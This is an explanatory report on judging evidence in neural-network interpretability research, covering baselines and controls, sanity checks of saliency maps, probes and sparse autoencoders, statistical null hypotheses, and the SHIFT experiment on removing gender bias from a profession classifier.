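# Rating the Evidence for Interpretability Results: Baselines, Toy Demonstrations and Informal Rankings

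## What an interpretability result claims and what it is compared with

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers. A training program sets these numbers by strengthening the connections that led to right answers and weakening the ones that led to wrong answers, billions of times over. The resulting system can translate, write code or label photographs, but it doesn't come with a list of the rules by which it does so. Interpretability researchers want to recover those rules, or pieces of them, and use them, for example, to catch a chatbot that lies or to remove a bias from a classifier without damaging the rest of the network.

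A neural network's internal signals are easier to access than to interpret. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, David Bau, who studies the internal mechanisms of networks at Northeastern University, told the writer Yascha Mounk that a neuroscientist can spend five years on a handful of neurons, whereas a computer scientist can look at billions of neural signals in a few minutes. With that much data, almost any pattern will turn up somewhere, and a pattern that looks like an explanation may explain nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a blunt history of this work on language models. Researchers first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, without success. In 2023 they had better luck with combinations of neurons, and hopes and funding rose. By 2024 and 2025, different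 teams were mapping the same model and reporting different results, features that had seemed crisp turned out to be vague, and attempts at useful work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Much of the argument since then has been about how far to believe a given result and what to compare it with.

### The tools

Astral Codex Ten uses a toy network with three neurons, which is enough to show what most of the tools do. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, and this network has three per input. A researcher might show the network text about cats in many contexts, average the activations and get [0.8, 0, 0.35]. This average defines a direction in three-dimensional space. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property, and the simplest kind measures how far new activations point along such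 a direction. If a new sentence gives [0.7, 0.1, 0.3], the researcher multiplies the matching entries and adds them up: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.665. A second sentence that gives [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores 0.035. With a cut-off at 0.3, the probe classifies only the first sentence as being about cats.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For example, adding the cat direction should make the model talk more about cats. Ablation means removing or neutralising an internal component to see what changes, for instance by holding neuron 1 at zero and checking whether the model stops talking about cats. A circuit is a set of internal components that researchers claim work together to carry out a particular behaviour.

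A model may also represent concepts with combinations of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept. All of these tools need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. Black-box methods, such as asking the model, use only its inputs and outputs.

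### Existence, cause and use

A paper that uses these tools may claim that a structure exists in the model, that the structure causes a behaviour, or that knowing about it is useful. These claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications, and a probe predicts from the model's activations, with 95% accuracy, whether the applicant is over 60.

The probe supports a claim of existence, namely that the activations contain information about age. For this the researcher needs to test the probe on applications that were not used to train it, and needs some assurance that the same probe would have failed if the model held no such structure. It might not fail, because the applicant's date of birth is on the form and a flexible enough probe may work out the age from almost any scrambled copy of the form. Its success would then reflect the probe's own computation rather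 than structure in the model.

Existence claims also depend on what counts as an instance. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that neurons are far tidier than researchers had believed. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job (a pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range). His 2023 project at OpenAI had judged only about 2% of neurons readable. He discusses a neuron in an early image model that fires for both cat faces and car fronts. For years researchers took it as proof of arbitrary mixing, but Cammarata points out that both images contain a pointed, V-shaped contour. Whether the neuron represents one concept or two depends on the definition. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines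 a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thought the work important but added that the 2% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. A count of this kind needs a definition strict enough that another team could apply it and get the same number.

Nothing so far shows that the loan model uses age. In the conversation with Mounk, Bau distinguishes the information a network contains from the information it uses, and a probe tests only what the network contains. To support a causal claim, the researcher has to intervene by ablating the age direction or pushing the activations along it. The loan decisions should then change as predicted, while an equally large push in an unrelated direction should leave them unchanged. The decisions may well not change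 under either intervention on age, because age could be present in the activations as a by-product of reading the form.

A result is useful if it helps people with a problem they have. Suppose the bank wants decisions that do not depend on age. Ablating the age direction may achieve that, but so may deleting the date of birth from the form, and only a comparison on the bank's own measure can show whether finding the direction helped. In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability work mainly by this kind of usefulness, which they call actionability and define as the extent to which insights enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. They consider both how concrete the proposed action is and whether anyone has validated it.

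There is a reasonable worry about agreeing with them completely. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for intervention. A method can improve a safety metric without teaching anyone anything about the model, or reveal real structure without beating a simple rival. The essay warns that researchers who set out to track both may end up tracking only intervention. The distinction seems right as a matter of logic. If deleting the date of birth works just as well, the bank doesn't need the age direction, even though the model still contains it.

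### Illusory insights and unimportant ones

In March 2025 Sam Marks, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described two worries about interpretability discoveries. The first is that an insight may be illusory. Saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image a classifier relied on, looked convincing, but they looked just as convincing for untrained networks. Researchers now know to run that sort of check, but they devised many such checks only after a particular kind of claim had appeared. New kinds of claims therefore tend to be made before researchers have a test that would show them to be illusory.

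He also worries that an insight may be true and still not matter. He gives the example of someone studying GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, who finds that for the single input "tough luck" a numerical quirk makes one internal vector 1.00001 times as large as it should be. It is unclear what anyone could do with that finding. He draws an analogy to neuroscience, which he says he knows nothing about. Some neuroscientists have long hoped that their discoveries would lead to a truth serum. The discoveries are mostly real, but as far as he knows, none has led to a serum that works better than alcohol. An outsider can't easily tell whether neuroscience is a few insights away from a better serum or nowhere near one.

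His answer to both worries is that more interpretability researchers, though not all, should show that their methods beat non-interpretability baselines on a downstream application, meaning a task whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability. Making a model more honest qualifies, but finding the circuit for some behaviour does not, because by definition only an interpretability method could do it, which leaves no baseline to beat. An illusory insight should fail when somebody tries to use it, and an insight that solves a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy problem, is less likely to be trivial.

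One reader objected that Claude Shannon's information theory proved useful far outside its original domain, and that its elegance was the best sign that it would. The reply was that plenty of elegant mathematics has no use, so elegance counts for little once a framework has gone a reasonable time without a single application, which leaves some room for new ideas. The argument for downstream tests also has a gap, because a method can succeed for a reason other than the one its inventors give. Success on a task makes it more likely that the method has some merit, but it does not show that the researchers' explanation is correct.

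### The terms of a fair fight

When an interpretability method outperforms its baselines, the strength of that evidence depends on which baselines were tested. In a fair comparison, the researcher states which data and what access to the model the task allows, and every method may use all of it. If a method for making a model more honest uses the model's internals and a set of honesty examples, then its baselines should include telling the model to be honest, putting the examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning (further training) the model on them. The comparison must also include the best existing baseline, not just the best one the researchers knew of. For example, a crude word-deletion baseline turned out to match Marks's own method for removing gender bias from a classifier.

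What counts as a baseline depends partly on how interpretability is defined. The follow-up essay, *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, reserves the word for techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. A probe used purely as a classifier is then a baseline, even though it reads activations, because nobody needs to understand anything for it to work. If a sparse autoencoder performs worse than such a probe, the result counts against interpretability as a whole under this definition, whereas under a looser one it only shows that one white-box method did worse than another.

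A comparison can also be unfair to interpretability methods. *Pando*, a benchmark for comparing these methods with black-box ones, criticizes an earlier benchmark, AuditBench, for this. In AuditBench, the black-box method was Petri, an automated tool for interrogating models, which ran on a high budget, while the sparse autoencoder results came from a fixed set of 50 prompts. *Pando* concedes that an unrestricted comparison may suit practical purposes, but it gives every method the same inputs so that a difference in scores cannot come from one method having asked more or better questions.

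Marks distinguishes "fair fights" from two tougher kinds of contest, "no holds barred" and "in the wild". His follow-up essay illustrates the differences with a classifier trained on chest X-rays. All the X-rays that show pneumonia come from hospital A and all the clear ones from hospital B, so the classifier learns to tell the hospitals apart.

- In a fair fight, everyone has to make do with those X-rays, however artificial the restriction, and the best pneumonia detector wins.
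- With no holds barred, a rival may go and fetch clear X-rays from hospital A, and the interpretability method has to beat that as well.
- In the wild, the problem is one that people actually have, and fetching the X-rays may mean moving sick patients and spending a lot of money.

He thinks fair fights already supply most of the validation, since the harder contests bring in a different matter, whether the problem is likely to come up at all. That is plausible as far as the reality of the insight goes. A hospital deciding what to buy would want to see the other contests. (Researchers have drawn up finer ladders too, one of them with five tiers.)

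According to the heuristic in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, ordinary training on examples will probably work better than interpretability if a behaviour is easy to provoke and easy to spot. Sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering its user, is such a behaviour. Interpretability has better prospects where something blocks ordinary training, either because the overseers do not know enough to judge the model's output or because, as with the X-rays, they cannot get data that separate what they want from what they do not. Losing to ordinary training on sycophancy is therefore weaker evidence against an interpretability method than losing on the X-rays would be. For day-to-day work, DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods and designing new ones only once these have failed.

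Marks draws two lessons from the discovery of a strong new baseline. The first is that the task was easier than it looked, so the original success validates the method less than people had thought. The second is that tasks on which interpretability can outperform other methods are rarer than people had thought, which is bad news for the whole field. How much weight each lesson deserves depends on the baseline. If the baseline is arguably an interpretability technique itself, it mostly reduces the credit due to the older method and leaves the credit due to the field about the same.

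### Controls and baselines

A baseline is a competing method on the same task, while a control is a run of the same method where the claimed structure is absent. For the loan model, a control would be to train the age probe on the activations of an untrained copy of the network. If the probe scores 95% there too, its success on the trained model is no evidence that the model learned anything about age. A baseline would be to delete the date of birth. If that makes the decisions as independent of age as the interpretability method does, it weakens the claim of usefulness but not the claim of existence.

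A method can also beat its baselines but fail its control. Suppose a steering vector makes a chatbot more honest than any prompt does, but a random vector of the same length makes it equally honest. The method may be worth using, but the experiment has not identified a direction for honesty.

Marks similarly separates whether a method works as intended from whether it outperforms other techniques, and he thinks people underrate the second question. When a crude baseline performs as well as a clever method, the clever method may have succeeded only because it was doing the same crude thing in a roundabout way. In that case it would also fail on harder cases, so its defenders can't assume that it would keep working where they expect the baseline to fail.

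The term "baseline" is not used consistently. Mechanistic Validity's methods guide, *How to Report a Baseline*, uses "random-vector baseline" for what this report calls a control, in which the researcher replaces the claimed components with random directions and repeats the measurement. In the guide's example, the claimed circuit scores 0.48 and random vectors score 0.44, a gap the guide attributes to noise. In attribution methods, which divide responsibility for an output among the parts of the input, "baseline" means a reference input such as an all-black image. This report does not use the term in that sense.

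### What a control does to the odds

Some invented numbers show why controls matter so much. Suppose a researcher claims to have found a structure, and a reader thinks the claim as likely true as false, which is odds of 1 to 1. The researcher reports a result that would appear 90% of the time if the claim were true. It sounds strong. But suppose the same result would appear 60% of the time if the claim were false, because the method tends to produce attractive pictures whatever it is pointed at. By Bayes' rule the reader multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two chances:

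90 / 60 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

Now the researcher adds a control, and a result that passes it would appear only 5% of the time if the claim were false. For simplicity, leave the 90% as it was:

90 / 5 = 18, so the odds become 18 to 1, or about 95%.

A reader who initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true would raise that to about 14% after seeing the uncontrolled result, or to about 67% after seeing the controlled one.

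In practice nobody knows these percentages, and a control reduces the chance of a false success only by ruling out particular explanations. Comparing a result with one from an untrained network, for example, doesn't show whether the researcher picked the one example in fifty that worked. Still, the arithmetic shows that reducing the chance of a false success helps more than polishing the original result. If the result would appear 99% of the time under a true claim but still 60% of the time under a false one, a reader who began at even odds gets to only about 62%.

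## Tests on untrained networks: saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders

The easiest control in interpretability is to run a method on a network that has learned nothing. Saliency maps, Marks's example of an illusory insight, are the best-known method to fail this check. Similar checks later weakened claims based on probes and sparse autoencoders. The checks randomise different things, so what a pass or a failure means depends on the check.

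### Saliency maps

The simplest kind of saliency map uses each pixel's gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score for, say, "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Most other kinds are variations on this. "Gradient times input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, and Integrated Gradients does something similar with gradients averaged along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. GradCAM uses the gradients at a late layer to produce a coarser map, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backpropagation.

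Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these methods in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. For Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, they did this in 17 steps, from the output end towards the input, redrawing the maps after each step. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If a map explains how images relate to their labels, it should look different for this network and for one trained with the correct labels.

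The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and in the first test their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after many steps of randomization, so a person looking at them might have noticed nothing wrong. The maps from before and after randomization also remained similar when the researchers ranked pixels by importance and ignored whether each counted for or against the label. When they took the sign into account, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

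Part of the reason is that some methods multiply the gradient by the input. This is roughly like multiplying a photograph by random numbers, which produces a grainy photograph in which the bird is still recognisable. The other part comes from convolution, in which image classifiers slide small filters across a picture. Adebayo and colleagues work this out for a network with one filter, and a row of eight pixels can illustrate it. Suppose the pixels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, a dark stretch followed by a bright one, and the filter is three arbitrary numbers, −2, −1 and 2. The network multiplies each group of three neighbouring pixels by these numbers, adds up the products, sets negative totals to zero and sums the remaining totals.

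- In the dark stretch each total is −2 − 1 + 2 = −1, which becomes zero.
- In the bright stretch each total is −10 − 5 + 10 = −5, which also becomes zero.
- At the boundary, the groups (1, 1, 5) and (1, 5, 5) give 7 and 3, which remain.

Only the pixels near the edge affect the output, so the gradient map is 0, 0, −2, −3, 1, 2, 0, 0. The map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained.

An edge detector is a standard image-processing program that highlights sharp transitions without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to the maps from the methods that failed. The output could pass for an explanation because people would expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's edges. Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that edges catch the human eye, so these maps match people's intuitions whether or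 not the maps reflect the model. They also cite two experiments. In one, saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images, and in the other they helped only weakly.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a correct explanation and an edge map may both outline it, so the test has little chance of telling them apart. Guided Backpropagation's failure is therefore weaker evidence against it, but the method is still a poor choice for someone who is debugging a network and gets the same map after randomizing its weights.

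It is even easier to read too much into a pass. Imagine a program that adds up a network's weights, uses the total to start a random-number generator and prints the resulting noise as a saliency map. The map would change completely if the network were randomised, so the program would pass the first test, but it would explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier, finds little similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which isn't enough to support that conclusion.

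Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of SmoothGrad, another method that Adebayo and colleagues tested, partly defended saliency maps after a talk by Marks. He said they might give real insight in some settings, and mentioned researchers who had used them to notice that some of their images had the labels written inside the picture. Marks passed this on without having looked into it. If the story is right, the maps were useful to those researchers, since a classifier that relies on written labels is a serious problem. How far the story supports the maps as explanations depends on which method the researchers used. Writing is full of edges, so even an edge detector might have drawn someone's attention to it, but it could not have shown whether the classifier relied on the writing.

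### Probes

To test a probe, a researcher can randomise the network, as with saliency maps, or leave the network unchanged and train the probe on a task with random answers. The second test measures how much the probe can achieve by memorising.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict random tags from the output of ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers that depends on the context. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read a word's part of speech from such numbers with high accuracy. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags. The word "dog" might get the adverb tag in every sentence, for example. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can predict them only by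 recognising each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

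The linear probe and the 1,000-unit probe had similar accuracy on the real task. But the larger probe could also learn nearly 93% of an arbitrary list, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy and more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not help, as the larger probe's selectivity with dropout was 4.1.

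Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a version of ELMo that kept its learned word vectors but had random weights in the layers that combine words with their context. The linear probe was almost as accurate on this network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second trained layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the probe learned the random tags to 75.7% accuracy on the untrained network and only 65.2% on the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the identity of each word is harder to read from the trained layer, so a probe that still does well there must be using something the layer computes.

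High selectivity makes memorisation a less likely explanation of a probe's success, but these figures also show that it doesn't tell us where the information came from. The untrained layers had a selectivity of 20.6, which can't reflect anything those layers learned and presumably came from the trained word vectors underneath. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless takes high selectivity to mean that a probe succeeds because the representation encodes the property.

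*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure more directly. Its probe, which works by prompting a model, scored 74.48% on a random-tag task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that gap, it would be the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. If that were so, a probe should score equally well on random tags whatever representation it reads. Hewitt and Liang's own figures do not fit the assumption either, since the same kind of linear probe scored 75.7% on one set of layers and 65.2% on another. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on one network than for grading a finding.

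Researchers still use control tasks, and the better versions target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among states from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between states and labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, which is fairly good evidence that the probes use more than position.

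### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder produces tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers grade them automatically. In one common procedure, a language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature, such as "sentiment terms". A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature. If the predictions are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

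Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on networks with random weights. For each of several Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained sparse autoencoders on the trained model, on the same model before training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar magnitude. As a control, they also replaced each token (a word or piece of a word) in the trained model's input with random noise, drawn anew every time the token appeared.

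In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The autoencoders' reconstruction quality was also often similar. In the smallest models the random networks scored lower, which fits an earlier study where the same kind of score distinguished trained from random single-layer networks. Another team, using chess games as data, had found that sparse autoencoders extracted considerably better structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language behaves differently because its concepts are already sparse in the raw text, where a word like "serendipitous" is rare and meaningful when it appears.

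This suggestion helps explain how a random network can yield interpretable features. Random weights scramble a given token in much the same way each time it appears, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that is active on "cat" and little else. Such a feature is easy to describe. The researchers tested for this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, they became less token-specific in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract things. So the trained networks did contain something that the random ones lacked, but the standard score didn't detect it.

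Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to prove learned computation, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They also point out that a random network still computes something simple, which an autoencoder may be describing faithfully. Random weights therefore control for what training added, but they still leave something to find. The noise control comes closer to a case with nothing to find.

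Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds one direction per feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original activations. One version had a random decoder that training could not change, and another had a random encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder started at random and could move only a limited distance. They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

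They used four measures. Reconstruction and automated interpretability are the ones described above. Sparse probing asks how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing changes features to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while it continues to say that people in Paris speak French. These are typical scores, with 1 as the best possible:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | One half fully frozen |
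|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 (decoder), 0.60 (encoder) |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | about 30% of features above 0.7 (encoder) |
| Sparse probing | 0.70 | at most 0.07 lower | 0.70 (decoder), 0.65 (encoder) |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 (decoder), 0.63 (encoder) |

The paper's main claim is that its random baselines match trained autoencoders. The evidence is clearest for sparse probing, where a completely random decoder did as well as a trained one. This is probably because the test picks the best of 73,728 features, some of which will line up with almost any concept by luck. On the other measures, the close matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is a weaker control than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means the same direction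 and 0 a perpendicular one. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep 0.8 of its random start and still add 0.6 of something learned. A soft-frozen direction could thus reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

The fully frozen versions are a cleaner comparison, although the other half of the autoencoder could still learn. They did clearly worse on reconstruction and causal editing. The results are a good reason to distrust sparse probing scores and to be somewhat cautious about the rest, but "match" is too strong a word for them.

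Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They built activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder all accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. This is stronger evidence against using reconstruction as a test than the frozen versions provide, although the artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and say it is not a verdict on the technique. They add that a new autoencoder which clearly outperformed the frozen versions would have better evidence behind it. (How sparse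 autoencoders do against other methods on practical tasks is a separate question.)

### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. These were false positives, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places each have a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, about 500 will.

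Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same trouble and should adopt a similar remedy. In their view an explanation is an estimate, like an average computed from a survey. Researchers should therefore state a null hypothesis, an account of the network on which the claimed finding is an accident, and work out how often their method would do as well if that account were true. For a probe, the procedure is as follows:

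1. Train the probe on the real network and record its accuracy.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights, and train a new probe on each.
3. Count the copies on which the probe does at least as well as on the real network.
4. Add 1 to the count and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

With 20 random copies, a probe that beats all of them gets a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy does as well as the probe, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the finding fails the test. The p-value estimates how often a good result would appear if the claim were false, but only for the kind of falsehood that the random copies represent. The earlier example with Bayes' rule used an invented number for this rate.

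The paper tries this on three probing tasks, each with 20 random networks. The first is to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model. Probes on every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. A random BERT still gives "awful" and "superb" different activations, which may be enough for a probe to learn from. In the second task, part-of-speech tagging, only BERT's middle layers passed. The third task is to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names using a small Pythia model, and its final layers passed comfortably.

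Failing this test doesn't prove that the structure is absent. On the film reviews, the trained network's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, and the trend might have been significant with more random networks. Testing every layer also requires a correction for multiple comparisons, as the salmon study showed. BERT has 12 layers, so the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 12, which gives about 0.4%. With 20 random networks the p-value can't fall below 4.8%, so no layer could pass after this correction. Passing would require at least 239 random networks.

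The choice of null hypothesis matters just as much. In the geography task, the random networks kept the trained model's word vectors, which already contain some information about where places are, so a pass means that the later layers add something to those vectors. If the researchers had randomised the vectors too, a pass might have reflected only the trained vectors.

Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar". A probe for age could pass this test even if a network's loan decisions did not depend on age. Methods that intervene on the network also need a null hypothesis. Causal abstraction, for example, matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm and checks the match by intervening. The paper cites a proof that this method can in general produce explanations even for random networks.

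In their view, the deeper problem is that the data often fit more than one explanation, as when several circuits fit the same behaviour. Even if a trained network scores better than every random one, many incompatible explanations can still fit it. They propose that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how to count its errors, and then report all the explanations that fit about equally well. They describe this framework as tentative, and their experiments cover only the comparison with random networks.

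## Removing gender bias from a classifier: the SHIFT experiment

A comparison with random networks can show that a trained network contains structure, but not that anyone can use it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to use such structure in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), is meant to stop a classifier from relying on a spurious cue, which predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. They tested it on a classifier that relied on gender when predicting people's professions from their biographies. SHIFT clearly beat the baseline in their paper, but word deletion later matched it.

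The biographies come from De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*. They collected 397,340 biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and removed the opening sentence of each, which names the occupation. One of their classifiers recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than there was in the data.

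### The task and its rules

Marks and colleagues used only two of the occupations and made the problem as hard as possible by using labelled data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The goal is a classifier that predicts profession accurately on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The labelled data can't show which rule is wanted, because "nurses are the people who work in hospitals" and "nurses are the women" fit the labels equally well.

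Most methods for removing a spurious cue need labelled examples where the cue and the right answer come apart, such as a few male nurses. The rules of this task forbid that. A method may use:

- the labelled biographies of male professors and female nurses;
- the language model Pythia-70M, including its internals;
- unlabelled general text, which the researchers took from a large public collection, The Pile;
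- a person's judgement about what is relevant to someone's profession.

One reader objected that The Pile presumably mentions male nurses, so using it to interpret features gives indirect access to the forbidden cases. Marks replied that the labelled biographies alone would probably have been enough. A feature active only on female pronouns is easy to recognise there, although the biographies can't rule out that it responds to those pronouns only when they refer to a nurse. That seems right for pronouns, but Marks grants that this kind of doubt could be more serious for subtler cues.

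### How SHIFT works

1. **Train the classifier.** The researchers run each biography through Pythia-70M, average the activations of the second-to-last layer over all the words, and train a linear classifier on the averages. The language model itself stays as it was.
2. **Find the features it relies on.** Sparse autoencoders split the activations throughout the model into features. For each feature, the researchers estimate how much the classifier's error would change if they held the feature at zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they use gradients. If a feature's activity is 2, and the error rises by 0.1 on average for each unit of activity removed, the estimated effect is 0.2. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
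3. **Judge each feature.** A person looks at the passages where the feature is most active and at the words whose probabilities change most without it. One feature was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so the researchers marked it for removal. Another was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
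4. **Ablate.** They hold those 55 features at zero.
5. **Retrain.** This step is optional. They train the linear classifier again on the same labelled biographies, with the 55 features still at zero.

Their baseline was concept bottleneck probing. They chose 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and measured how similar each biography's activations were to those of each keyword. The classifier used only these 20 similarity scores. Marks later said this was the only reasonable baseline he could think of that obeyed the rules. They also trained an "oracle" on balanced data with the correct labels, which breaks the rules but shows what a classifier of this kind can achieve.

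| Method | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's prediction matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

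Because the groups are equally large, we can use the first two columns to calculate the average accuracy on male nurses and female professors, the two groups missing from the labelled data. This average is profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50. For the original classifier it is 61.9 − 87.4 + 50 = 24.5%, much worse than guessing. For SHIFT with retraining it is 91.1%.

The researchers also tried SHIFT with individual neurons in place of autoencoder features, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. They then gave the neuron version an unfair advantage by using the balanced data to pick the 55 that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating these neurons raised profession accuracy to only 75.5%. Ablating 55 autoencoder features picked the same way raised it to 88.5%, the same as when people chose the features. So autoencoder features were better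 units to work with than neurons, and people could tell fairly well which features to remove.

### Deleting the words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a much simpler approach. Its author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary linear classifier on the remaining text. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, this classifier reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly above SHIFT on both. The approach needed no autoencoders and no labelled biographies beyond those the rules allow.

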